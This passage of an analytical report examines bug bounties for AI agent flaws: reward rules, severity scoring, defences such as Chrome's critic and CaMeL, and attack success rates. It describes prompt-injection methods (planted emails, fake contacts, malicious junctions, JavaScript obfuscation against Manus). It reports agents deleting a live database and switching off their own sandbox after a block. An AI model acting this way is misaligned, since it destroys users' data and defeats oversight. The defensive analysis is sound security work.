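Confirmation would also prevent fewer accidents than this argument implies. According to РИАМО, Cyera estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases it examined. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, and a busy developer at PocketOS might well have approved deleting what looked like a test volume. Crane complained that Railway didn't even require anyone to type "DELETE" to confirm, but if that request had gone to the agent holding the token, the agent could have typed the word itself. A missing check can still be a defect even if it would only work sometimes, but its absence doesn't prove that having it would have saved the data.

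Supporters of paying can also argue that an attacker could later cause the same kind of accident on purpose. For example, the junctions in the September deletion resemble the symbolic links in Wiz's attack on coding agents. An attacker could publish a project with junctions pointing to common places for personal documents, then wait for someone to ask an agent to clean up the test folder. The attacker wouldn't have to plant any instructions. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone has done this, and it would work only if the agent deleted files in the same careless way, but a researcher could test it on their own computer.

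An attacker could also cause the agent to email the wrong Mike on purpose. Many mail programs save the people a user writes to as contacts. A stranger could call himself Mike, exchange a few messages with the user about the project, and hope that the agent picks him when the user next asks it to send Mike an update. This might work quite well if the agent favors recent correspondents.

However, the possibility that an attacker might someday use the same route isn't by itself a good reason to pay for accident reports. If a researcher demonstrates such an attack, existing programs can consider the report under their ordinary rules. Without a demonstration, the same claim applies to almost every powerful tool an agent has, and accepting it would make any agent that can send email count as a vulnerability. Accident reports are still valuable as leads for finding attacks.

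The argument from missing checks is stronger because it doesn't depend on a hypothetical attacker. It supports paying for a narrow group of reports that involve no attacker, those in which a researcher shows that a product takes an irreversible and seriously harmful action without a safeguard that the vendor promises or recommends. It gives little support for paying for reports that show only a model's poor judgment.

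### Six cases

The following table applies these arguments to six cases, from a deliberate attack to a user's own mistake. In each case, the agent belongs to the company whose rules apply.

| What happened | Likely result under current rules | Best reason not to pay | Best reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the bank's letter, and it does | Could qualify at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | The attack may be too unreliable | A stranger has used the victim's authority |
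| A user asks for headphones, and the agent buys them from a criminal's fake shop | Uncertain at Google, possible at OpenAI | The user did ask for a purchase | The agent paid without showing who would get the money |
| A colleague's email says "please cancel Thursday's meeting," and the assistant cancels it while summarizing the inbox | Weak as an accident, stronger if a researcher repeats it as an attack | The colleague meant no harm, and the user can restore the meeting | Anyone who can email the user can change the calendar |
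| A coding agent runs into a credential error and deletes a live database | Outside Google's and Microsoft's wording, possible at OpenAI | Nobody can reliably repeat the agent's decision | One unapproved call destroyed data permanently |
| The agent sends the project update to the wrong Mike | Outside Google's and Microsoft's wording, weak at OpenAI | The request was ambiguous | The agent guessed when it could have asked |
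| The user names the wrong folder, approves an accurate deletion prompt and loses the files | Doesn't qualify | The agent did what the user said | None, unless the product promised a way to undo it |

The meeting example is the hardest to handle under rules that require an attacker. The colleague wrote an honest message to the user, who would have read it and decided what to do, but the assistant treated it as an order. This counts as an indirect prompt injection under Siu and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require intent to harm.

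A researcher could send the same sentence from a second test account and describe the sender as an attacker. The email, tool call and canceled meeting would be identical, but the report would now look like the kind that Google and OpenAI consider. So the attacker requirement shouldn't stop a well-informed researcher from reporting this flaw, although Google might still find that a canceled meeting has too little security impact. It could easily stop an ordinary user, who would truthfully report that a colleague's innocent email had confused the assistant. If a reviewer closed that report because no attacker was involved, the flaw would remain, and an attacker could use it to cancel the user's meetings.

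The database deletion is harder to reproduce. A researcher could plant text that tells the agent to delete the volume, but this would demonstrate a different failure, since no such text prompted the original agent. Both failures end with an unprotected call. If Cursor, Anthropic and Railway each received a report, Cursor could blame the model's judgment, Anthropic the broad token, and Railway the customer who created the token. Techzine argues that the infrastructure played as significant a role as the agent. An outsider could also prove a flaw most easily in the infrastructure, by showing, without an AI agent, that a token meant for a minor task can erase a volume and its backups in one call.

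## How are severity and payment decided?

Microsoft bases its reward for reporting a hijacked agent mainly on what the attacker could do and whether the attack required the victim to act. Google bases its reward on the type of harm and the importance of the product, then adjusts it for the quality of the report. The same flaw could earn $4,000 from Microsoft and $20,000 from Google.

### Microsoft's scale

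Microsoft rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data the same as one that performs privileged actions on that user's behalf. Both are Critical if the attack needs no user interaction ("zero click") and Important if it needs some ("one or more clicks"). Staff treat these ratings as guidelines.

The rating then sets the award. Under the Copilot rules that Microsoft revised on October 20, 2026, a complete report of inference manipulation, the type that includes prompt injection, earns $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if it is Important and $1,000 if it is Moderate. An incomplete report earns a tenth of these amounts. The program's top award, $30,000, is for flaws such as code injection, in which the service runs an attacker's code.

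Microsoft was less strict about weak reports in its Microsoft 365 Copilot event in early 2026. It paid $2,000, a quarter of the maximum, for a low-quality report of a Critical inference manipulation flaw. An incomplete report of the same flaw in consumer Copilot earns $800. Report quality could affect payments for agent flaws more than for most others, because a report may need to describe the whole mailbox before anyone can reproduce the attack.

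When Microsoft opened its Bing bounty in 2023, inference manipulation was one of three types of flaw that could earn the top reward of $15,000, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. The program's top reward has since doubled, while the maximum for inference manipulation has fallen by almost half. Microsoft may have decided that another example of a common, unsolved problem is worth less than the early ones were.

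### Google's price list

Google's AI program has eight categories, and TechRadar reports that changes to a victim's account or data are the most serious. At launch in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek, Google offered up to $20,000 for reports of such an attack on a flagship product and up to $15,000 on a standard one. The maximum for reports of sensitive data theft was $15,000 for flagship and standard products and $10,000 for others.

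The flagship tier included Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. Jules, Google's coding agent, was in the standard tier, although a coding agent can probably do more damage than a search page. The tiers therefore seem to reflect how important a product is to Google more than what its agent can do.

These amounts may have changed since launch. In August 2026, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo still listed rogue actions and data exfiltration as part of the program but gave no amounts.

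Google then multiplies the base reward. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the AI program uses the same multipliers as Google's other programs. In its general bounty rules, as they stood in February 2025, Google paid half the base amount for a low-quality report, the full amount for a good one and one and a half times the amount for an exceptional one. An exceptional report of a rogue action in a flagship product would therefore earn up to

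$$\$20{,}000 \times 1.5 = \$30{,}000$$

and a low-quality report up to $10,000. TechRadar says that novelty can also raise the reward. But report quality alone accounts for the whole increase to $30,000, the highest amount reported, so it is unclear what novelty adds.

To count as exceptional, a report must explain the root cause and propose a patch or an effective mitigation. Outsiders can't examine Gemini's internals to find out why it followed instructions in a calendar invitation. But Nassi and colleagues could explain how the invitation's title passed from one of Gemini's agents to another and suggest ways to block it. Google can probably expect no more than an explanation of how the product handles text and tools.

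Google's general rules also let the reward panel reduce a payment in fixed steps. The panel may do this if, for example, an attack requires significant user interaction, requires prior access to something the victim owns, or is possible but not exploitable in practice. In Google's examples, one step reduces a $5,000 reward to $3,133.70, and minor impact reduces a $10,000 reward to $7,500. It is unclear whether the AI program's panel applies these reductions.

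Chrome's program also offered up to $20,000 for attacks on the browser's agent, according to TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New AI Security Aims to Stop Hackers Cold*. The attacks had to be indirect prompt injections that caused rogue actions, data theft or a security bypass. The $20,000 limit may be out of date, because in May 2026 Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quoted Google's announcement that it was reducing some Chrome and Android rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that the base reward for memory safety flaws in Chrome was now $500, but did not mention the agent category.

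At launch, OpenAI offered at most $7,500 for safety reports, slightly less than Microsoft pays for a Critical prompt injection and much less than Google offered at its own launch.

### Pricing one email under both methods

Suppose a stranger's email makes an assistant permanently delete the user's files. In one version, the assistant deletes them while sorting new mail as the user sleeps. In the other, it deletes them only after the user clicks a "Summarize" button above the email. Assume that both companies accept the report and that Google's assistant is a flagship product.

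| | Microsoft, complete report | Microsoft, incomplete report | Google, good report | Google, exceptional report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No click | $8,000 (Critical) | $800 | Up to $20,000 | Up to $30,000 |
| One click | $4,000 (Important) | $400 | Up to $20,000, unless the panel reduces it | Up to $30,000, unless the panel reduces it |

The click halves Microsoft's award but probably doesn't affect Google's, since pressing an ordinary button hardly seems like significant user interaction. However, Google's *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set separate amounts for attacks that need minimal interaction and those that need several interactions.

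Microsoft has good reason to pay more for the version without a click, which can harm people who never open the assistant. But if the user types "summarize my inbox" and presses Enter, Microsoft's wording supports either rating. The user has interacted with the assistant, which suggests Important, but hasn't clicked anything, which suggests Critical. A Critical rating pays the researcher $4,000 more.

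Google's method avoids this problem, but the reward depends on where the files were. The maximum reward for deleting the same files through a standard product would be $15,000, even though the user's loss would be the same.

### Actions that are also leaks

Forwarding the bank's letter to a stranger is both an unauthorized action and a leak. Under Google's launch amounts, the choice of category can change the payment by up to $5,000 for a flagship product, or up to $7,500 if the report is exceptional. It doesn't change the payment for a standard product.

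SQ Magazine lists getting Gemini to summarize and send a user's private emails as data exfiltration, which suggests the lower reward. But Google has promised to pay the higher reward when a flaw counts as both abuse and a security problem. An action that leaks data may instead fall under two security categories. Paying the higher reward in that case would also be consistent with Google's promise, provided the researcher shows that sending the email was itself harmful.

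At Microsoft, the researcher may earn more by reporting the same attack as information disclosure rather than inference manipulation. The severity rating is the same either way, but under the Copilot award table Microsoft pays up to $12,000 for a Critical information disclosure flaw and up to $8,000 for inference manipulation. Microsoft gives each submission the highest award for which it qualifies, so a researcher who can show that the attack fits both categories should get $12,000. Microsoft may not agree that it fits both, because it lists a planted instruction as an example of inference manipulation.

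An email that makes the assistant resign from the user's job leaks nothing, so it couldn't qualify for Microsoft's information disclosure row. Microsoft may therefore pay less for an unauthorized action that leaks no data than for a leak, while Google pays more for unauthorized actions than for leaks in its flagship products.

### Where CVSS fits agents badly

Public records of software flaws usually rate severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. The Google and Microsoft reward tables described above don't use CVSS scores, but other companies and their customers often use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

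In version 3.1 of CVSS, a reviewer chooses from fixed options, each with a numerical value. Four options describe the attack: where it comes from ($AV$), how complex it is ($AC$), what privileges it needs ($PR$) and whether it needs user interaction ($UI$). Three more describe its effect on the confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$) of data or systems. For an attack that affects only the vulnerable component, the formulas are

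$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

If the impact is above zero, the score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

The file-deleting email comes over a network (0.85), needs no privileges (0.85) and reveals nothing (0), but it has a high impact on integrity and availability (0.56 each). If it also has low complexity (0.77) and needs no user interaction (0.85), exploitability is about 3.89 and impact about 5.18, which gives a score of 9.1. Changing the two most debatable options gives these scores:

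| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No user interaction | 9.1 (Critical) | 7.4 (High) |
| User interaction required | 8.1 (High) | 6.8 (Medium) |

CVSS version 3.1 counts user interaction if someone other than the attacker has to do something before the attack can work. Read literally, this includes asking an AI agent for an inbox summary. But a user who asks for a summary may never see the attacker's email, and so may have no chance to avoid the attack, unlike someone who opens a suspicious attachment. Version 4.0, published in 2023, separates passive from active interaction. Asking for a summary seems to count as passive, because the user doesn't knowingly do anything with the attacker's text.

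Complexity is the closest thing to a measure of reliability in version 3.1. A reviewer might choose "high" because the attacker can't control whether the model obeys, or "low" because sending another email is easy. Either way, an attack that works half the time can get the same score as one that works 1 percent of the time. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for attacks that may need several attempts, but it also has only two values. A model update can also change the success rate, which would make the published score out of date even if nothing else in the product has changed.

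Impact is hard to score when the harm happens outside the computer. The resignation email adds one message to the user's sent folder, but the user could lose their job, which the integrity rating doesn't directly measure. The no-click, low-complexity version scores 5.3 if a reviewer rates the impact on integrity as low, or 7.5 if they rate it as high because the agent impersonated the user in a serious matter.

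The scores for two flaws described earlier show how much these choices can matter. The flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel that let a model write files to the host computer scored 9.9, while the flaw that let GitHub Copilot turn on auto-approval in a settings file scored 7.8. In both cases, planted instructions could eventually let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

If both scores use version 3.1, much of the gap probably comes from where reviewers placed the attack. An attack that stays within one component can score at most 9.8, so a 9.9 means the reviewers counted an escape into another component, here from the sandbox to the host. The official record of the Copilot flaw describes code running locally. A local attack that needs user interaction but no privileges scores 7.8 if its complexity is low and all three impacts are high. The same attack would score 8.8 if the reviewers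 treated it as coming over a network, which is how a stranger's text might well reach the agent. Neither score measures how often a model would follow the instructions.

### What Google has paid

Google paid $17.1 million across all its bounty programs in 2025. heise and TechRadar both report that $890,000 of this, about 5 percent, was for AI flaws. heise attributes $390,000 of the AI total to the AI program that opened in October, while TechRadar attributes $350,000. Google's short review of the year gives neither figure, so one of them may be a copying error.

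SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI program. This is probably a mistake, because the program existed for only the last three months of the year, and Google paid for AI flaws through its abuse program before then. SecurityWeek's figure of $482,000 for the abuse program covers only "non-AI rewards," which suggests Google counted the earlier AI payments in the $890,000.

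The earlier totals don't settle the disagreement. Heise's figure implies that Google paid $500,000 for AI flaws outside the new program in 2025, while TechRadar's implies $540,000. Both amounts exceed the total of just over $430,000 that Google gave in October 2025 for all its AI rewards since 2023. The year-end total must include payments that the October figure left out, such as those for AI flaws made through other programs or late decisions on older reports. The best available estimate for the new program is between $350,000 and $390,000.

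Average payments were far below the maximum. Google paid an average of about $5,700 per report at its AI event in Tokyo and about $12,300 at its cloud event two months later. In the first year of its AI rewards, the average was less than $400 per report, although many of those reports probably earned nothing.

None of these totals separates rogue actions from data theft. Google breaks its payments down by program and event, so the figures don't show what share of the AI money it paid for unauthorized actions.

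### Are the rewards too low?

In 2026, researchers complained about cuts to Chrome's standard rewards, not specifically about agents. Google expected to pay more in total across all its programs that year, even though individual rewards were smaller.

An older objection is that criminals and exploit brokers pay more. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* says that they may, but that buyers could use the flaw against activists and other vulnerable people. It adds that researchers who report to Google get public credit and can discuss their work. Planted instructions may be worth less to a broker than the browser exploits discussed there, because they could stop working after the next model update.

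The companies' other rewards are a better basis for judging what they pay for agent flaws. In February 2025, Google's general program offered $50,000 for an access flaw that exposed especially sensitive personal data on its most important sites. Its AI program offered at most $15,000 before multipliers for stealing sensitive data through an assistant. An access flaw often works every time and may expose any account, whereas a planted email has to reach each victim and the model has to follow its instructions. That justifies some difference in reward, though perhaps not such a large one when the email works reliably and the attacker can send it to anyone.

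Google's $20,000 for a rogue action matches what its general program offered on those same sites for cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in the victim's browser. That program offered less, $5,000 to $15,000, for cross-site request forgery, the web attack most like the inbox example. Microsoft offers a maximum of $8,000 for each of these web attacks and for inference manipulation. Both companies therefore offer roughly as much for a hijacked agent as for an attack on one logged-in user, and much less than for a break-in to the service itself.

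The comparison to a forged web request is reasonable for an assistant that can only send mail. It is less convincing for one that can also delete files, run programs and unlock doors, because a forged request usually triggers one action on one site. Microsoft's $8,000 looks especially low for such an agent, although Microsoft can pay more at its discretion.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) says that little is known about how rewards affect the results of bounty programs. It studies how Google's July 2024 reward increase affected the number and quality of reports the company received. The increase came more than a year before the AI program opened, so even a strong response wouldn't show what Google should pay for a hijacked agent.

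## How are these flaws fixed, and do the fixes hold?

A vendor can permanently close a reported attack route by taking a tool away from the agent or by having ordinary software block a destination. Filtering hostile text or retraining the model usually makes attacks less likely to succeed, but doesn't rule them out. The permanent fixes tend to remove a feature people use, so vendors of agents that send mail or browse the web combine several weaker fixes.

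### What a vendor can change

Suppose a researcher reports the inbox example, in which a stranger's email makes an assistant forward a letter from the user's bank. The vendor has these options:

| Change | In the inbox example | Effect on the reported attack | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or narrow a tool | The assistant can read mail but not send it | Ends it | The assistant can't answer mail |
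| Restrict where output may go | The assistant can write only to approved addresses | Ends it, unless the attacker's address is approved | The user has to approve new addresses |
| Require approval | The assistant shows the recipient and waits for a click | Depends on whether the user notices | More interruptions |
| Filter the hostile input | A classifier looks for planted instructions in the email | Makes it less likely to work | Some honest messages get blocked |
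| Retrain the model | Developers train the model on similar attacks | Makes it less likely to work | The agent may abandon legitimate tasks |

The first two changes stop only the forwarding. An assistant that can't send mail might still leak the letter through an image URL, and the stranger's text could still distort the summary.

The vendor can reduce the drawbacks of the first change by giving the assistant the send-mail tool only when the user's request needs it, so a request for a summary would run without the tool. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, but it doesn't help a user who asks the assistant to answer the day's mail.

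### Limits with gaps

Software enforces a fixed limit the same way every time, but only where developers have put the check. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the firm Forever Security describes a missing check in Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code. Both restricted a local web page to reading files in its own project folder, but the restriction didn't cover web workers, background scripts that a page can start, so a worker could read any file on the disk. On its own machine, Forever collected login keys and access tokens after one click on a link in a malicious project.

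Engineers can close that gap by applying the folder check to workers too. The fix should last because it doesn't depend on how an attacker words anything. VS Code still had no fix on October 29, 2026, and neither did OpenAI's Codex, which had no folder check at all.

Cursor's gap was worse because the agent could switch off its own sandbox, so the sandbox offered little more protection than a written instruction. In Forever's test, a web page hid a command behind a button labeled "Start setup." The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user approved with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor patched the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it.

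Even a patch aimed at one narrow route can miss, as Perplexity's first fix for Comet's access to local files did.

### Filters and retraining

Filters have a different weakness, because an attacker can keep changing the text until it gets through. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs did this to Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Manus recognized Salt Labs' first hidden instructions as malicious and warned the user. Salt Labs then encoded a small program in JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus decoded the program and ran it on its server before warning the user.

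Meta fixed the flaw through its bug bounty, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*. A filter that recognizes JSFuck would still miss other encodings, while a rule against running code from emails would cover code in any encoding. SC Media similarly concludes that companies need to control what an agent does as well as inspect what it reads.

Filters can still help a great deal, though the benefit varies. Anthropic tested browser agents against a program that had 100 attempts per environment to find a working attack. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0 percent of the attacks with no safeguards, 7.6 percent with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The older safeguards therefore stopped very few attacks that the model didn't already resist.

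The same kind of filter can also help one model much more than another. In coding tests with extended thinking, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, probes that inspect incoming content cut the success rate of attacks on the older Opus 4.8 from 7.03 to 2.09 percent, but on Mythos 5 only from 0.45 to 0.41 percent.

A filter can stop the user's work along with the attack. Help Net Security describes tests of PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags, including the information the agent needed. Under one type of attack, a small model protected by PromptGuard completed only 16 percent of users' tasks.

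Retraining avoids that problem if the model learns to ignore the planted text and carry on. But more training examples don't always produce a more resistant model. The researchers who found two automated attack tools rewording the same few tricks also retrained their small test model, Qwen3-4B, separately on each tool's output. One tool, PISmith, had succeeded on 69 percent of 560 practice tasks, and the other, RL-Hammer, on 33 percent. They then tested both retrained models against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks worked on them. At worst, attackers hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger set of examples in 19 tasks and the other model in 11.

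Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups the researchers ran. They attribute this to the model learning to resist PISmith's few tricks and little else. A vendor that trains its model on every text submitted to a bounty may therefore gain less than the number of reports suggests, and one report of a new technique could be more useful than many variations of an old one.

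The researchers then built their own system, PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent before. Standard attacks almost never worked against it, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks across three models.

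### Chrome's checks on each action

Google combines most of these fixes in Chrome's browsing agent. As Parker explains, the main Gemini model is the planner, which reads web pages and chooses the next step. Google marks outside text so that the planner gives it less weight than the user's instructions, and has trained the model on known attacks. Google assumes that a hostile page will sometimes succeed despite these defenses, so it places further checks between the planner and the browser.

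Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a planted product review tells it to open the user's webmail and send a bank letter to a stranger. Under Chrome's full design, the attack would have to get past these checks:

1. A classifier scans each page for planted instructions while the planner works. If it recognizes the review as an attack, Chrome prevents actions based on it.
2. If the classifier misses the review and the planner proposes opening the webmail site, a separate model decides whether that site is relevant to buying a T-shirt. This model doesn't see the shop's page.
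3. If the model wrongly allows the site, the planner may propose sending the letter. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries a different plan, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.
4. If the critic approves the action, the agent should still try to get the user's confirmation before sending.

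The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the raw web content. Parker says this prevents a web page from poisoning it directly. A hostile page could still influence the critic indirectly, because the critic judges proposals from a planner that has read the page.

Isolation also limits what the critic can catch. The critic can easily reject sending a bank letter when the task is to buy a T-shirt, because the two are unrelated. But if the user had asked the agent to answer the day's mail, sending a message would fit the task. To detect that this message should not go to this address, the critic might need the text of the original emails, which is untrusted content that Google keeps from it.

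### Chrome's limits on sites

Chrome's other main defense restricts which sites the agent can use during a task. Browsers already have a same-origin policy, which stops one site's code from reading another site's data. An agent can undo this protection because, as *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains, it keeps a history of what it has observed, so data from one page can remain available when it moves to the next. A malicious shop can't read the user's webmail directly, but it might get the agent to read the mail and type it into the shop's form.

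Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven agentic browsers for this problem in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Four gave attackers ways around the policy, according to the University of Washington, and the researchers successfully attacked one. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits had already recommended extending the policy to agents. It withheld the names of the products it attacked because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

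Google's full design gives each task two sets of sites. The agent can only read from sites in the first set, $R$, and can read from and act on sites in the second, $W$. Information can therefore travel only in this direction:

$$R \cup W \longrightarrow W$$

If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site belongs in $R$ and the grocery shop in $W$. A planted comment under the recipe might still get the agent to order the wrong ingredients, but it couldn't make the agent type the user's address into the recipe site. Chrome also hides embedded frames, such as advertisements, from sites outside both sets. The limit would help less if the attacker could read part of a site in $W$, such as the shop's public reviews, because the agent could post private data there.

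Chrome first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker doesn't explain how that version treated a site the agent only needed to read. If Chrome put the recipe site in $W$, the agent could also have typed on it, and if Chrome left reading unrestricted, the agent could have read data from unrelated sites. Either would be weaker than the full design. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again described limiting the agent to relevant sites but did not mention separate sets for reading and acting.

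Chrome's ordinary code can withhold a page from the planner every time, but a model decides which sites are relevant, and it can be wrong. Chrome is stricter about web addresses that the planner writes itself. A fixed check allows only known public addresses, which should stop an attacker from getting the agent to put private data in a new one.

This design gives bounty researchers specific claims to test. A researcher who gets the agent to type on a site outside the permitted set has broken a boundary, whatever text they used. But if they get the gating model to classify an irrelevant site as relevant, Google could treat that as a model error, as it could with a missed confirmation.

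### CaMeL and its separation of planning from data

Parker says that Google based the critic partly on the "dual-LLM pattern," which divides the work between two models, and partly on CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data more strictly than Chrome does. One model takes the user's request and writes the plan as a short program before any email or web page can affect it. A second model reads the outside content and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against rules before a tool call.

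In the inbox example, the plan would be to fetch the messages, summarize them and show the result. It has no step for sending mail, and the stranger's paragraph can't add one. The second model might still put a false sentence in the summary, because the separation protects only the sequence of actions, not the accuracy of the text.

This protection makes some ordinary requests difficult. If the user says, "Do what Priya asks in her last message," the agent can't write its plan without reading that message. If the user wants to reply to an address given in an email, a strict rule would have to block the reply or ask for approval, because the address comes from untrusted data. An agent built this way offers a stronger guarantee, but it can't do some tasks or has to ask more questions.

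Unlike CaMeL, Chrome's planner keeps changing its plan as it reads pages, which it needs to do on unfamiliar websites. Google uses the critic and the site limits to contain the consequences, but its guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because a page can still influence which actions the planner proposes.

### How often attackers still succeed

Public contests give an idea of how models perform against determined people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest where nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations. When participants tried to get agents to reveal confidential information, attacks through outside content succeeded 29.8 percent of the time, and direct requests succeeded 7.8 percent of the time. The total number of violations includes prohibited text as well as unauthorized actions.

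The later contest described by Dziemian and colleagues comes closer, because most scenarios required a specific harmful tool call. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 percent. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents using ordinary tools, at 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent against agents operating a screen and 2.5 percent against coding agents.

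Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants knew so much about their targets. They also found that the attacks that were hardest to achieve transferred most widely to other models. The 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. If a vendor fixes such an attack in its own model, the attack may still work on other vendors' models.

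Newer models do better on similar tests. The rates below estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, for two sets of attacks from Gray Swan. The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's test, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's test, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not tested |
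| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 8.5% |

The two columns don't show how much safer Opus 5 is than Astra. Sol did worse on OpenAI's set, which suggests that the set was harder, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic tested its own models without additional ones. But each company's newer model did considerably better than its predecessor on the same test. OpenAI attributes its improvement to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker keeps producing new attacks for the model to resist. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77 percent for Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

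The best published result comes from Anthropic's browser test, which had 129 environments and ten attempts in each. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7 percent against Opus 5. With auto mode and probes on incoming content as safeguards, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Opus 5.

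The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* set this result beside OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successes are compatible with a fair number of remaining weak spots. If the 129 environments were a random sample of browsing tasks, the share of tasks that attackers could break within ten attempts might still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

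at 95 percent confidence. They were not a random sample, since Anthropic chose them to contain strong attacks, so the true share for everyday tasks may be lower. It could also rise once attackers have studied the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have bypassed other defenses whose developers had reported no successful attacks at all.

Outside researchers keep finding ways to break AI agents. Four teams did so in different ways within ten days in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists Claude for Chrome among the targets. Some products have few published figures to compare with such findings. VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models in a mid-2026 comparison, although Parker says Google measures attack success internally while developing Chrome. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no agent-specific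 safety evaluations or third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet.

OpenAI also measured harmful actions in workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, which are closer to the wrong Mike case than to a planted email. Without a written policy on when to ask for approval, Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0 percent and Astra's was 6.8 percent. With the policy, the rates fell to 7.4 and 4.3 percent. The policy greatly helped Sol, the older model, but a model can still fail to follow it. It also didn't lower Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it.

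### What bounties add

Google reported about one protective change for every six AI reports in the first year, which comes to about 23 changes. Its wider program had a similar rate, so AI reports were about as likely to be useful as conventional ones. Google did not publish how many of the changes concerned unauthorized actions or how many still worked a year later.

Bounties seem best at finding flaws that a vendor's standard tests miss. An automated attacker that rewrites emails may never try JSFuck, and a test of planted instructions won't reveal that a folder check ignores web workers. People who attack the finished product can look for both. Anthropic had included live bug bounty results in earlier system cards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model, so the launch figures had no bounty results.

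Bounty programs also have to accept the right reports. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's findings because the user had agreed to trust the project folder. Anthropic turned down Forever's July 23, 2026 report but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. If both reports described the same flaw, the outcome depended on the reviewer or on how the researchers presented the flaw.

Fixing a flaw reduces harm to users only if the fix holds, criminals were likely to exploit the flaw, and they don't switch to another method. Attackers who plant instructions can sometimes switch just by rewording an email.

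Chrome's handling of memory errors suggests how a bounty could track progress. In 2024, according to Google, Chrome stopped treating a class of these errors as exploitable when a protection called MiraclePtr covered them, and raised its reward for bypassing MiraclePtr to $250,128. Researchers then looked for holes in the protection instead of reporting individual memory errors. Chrome's rules for agents already reward bypassing mitigations, but Google can't yet stop paying for successful prompt injections, because none of its defenses against them is as dependable as MiraclePtr.

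In the same year, Android's programs received 8 percent fewer reports, while the number of critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2 percent. Google took this as a sign of success, because researchers told it that Android's improved security was their main difficulty. That is evidence that flaws had become harder to find, but it doesn't measure attacks on Android users. Reports can also fall because researchers move to other products.

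The large improvements from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Sol to Astra are evidence that the newer AI agents resist more attacks in tests. Neither company has separated the effect of bounty reports from that of its own automated attackers, and success rates in tests don't measure how many people were harmed. Vendors could learn more by rerunning every rewarded attack on each new release and searching their own records for the same technique before and after the fix. If the technique had never appeared outside the researcher's account, the fix may have prevented a future attack but could not have reduced existing harm.
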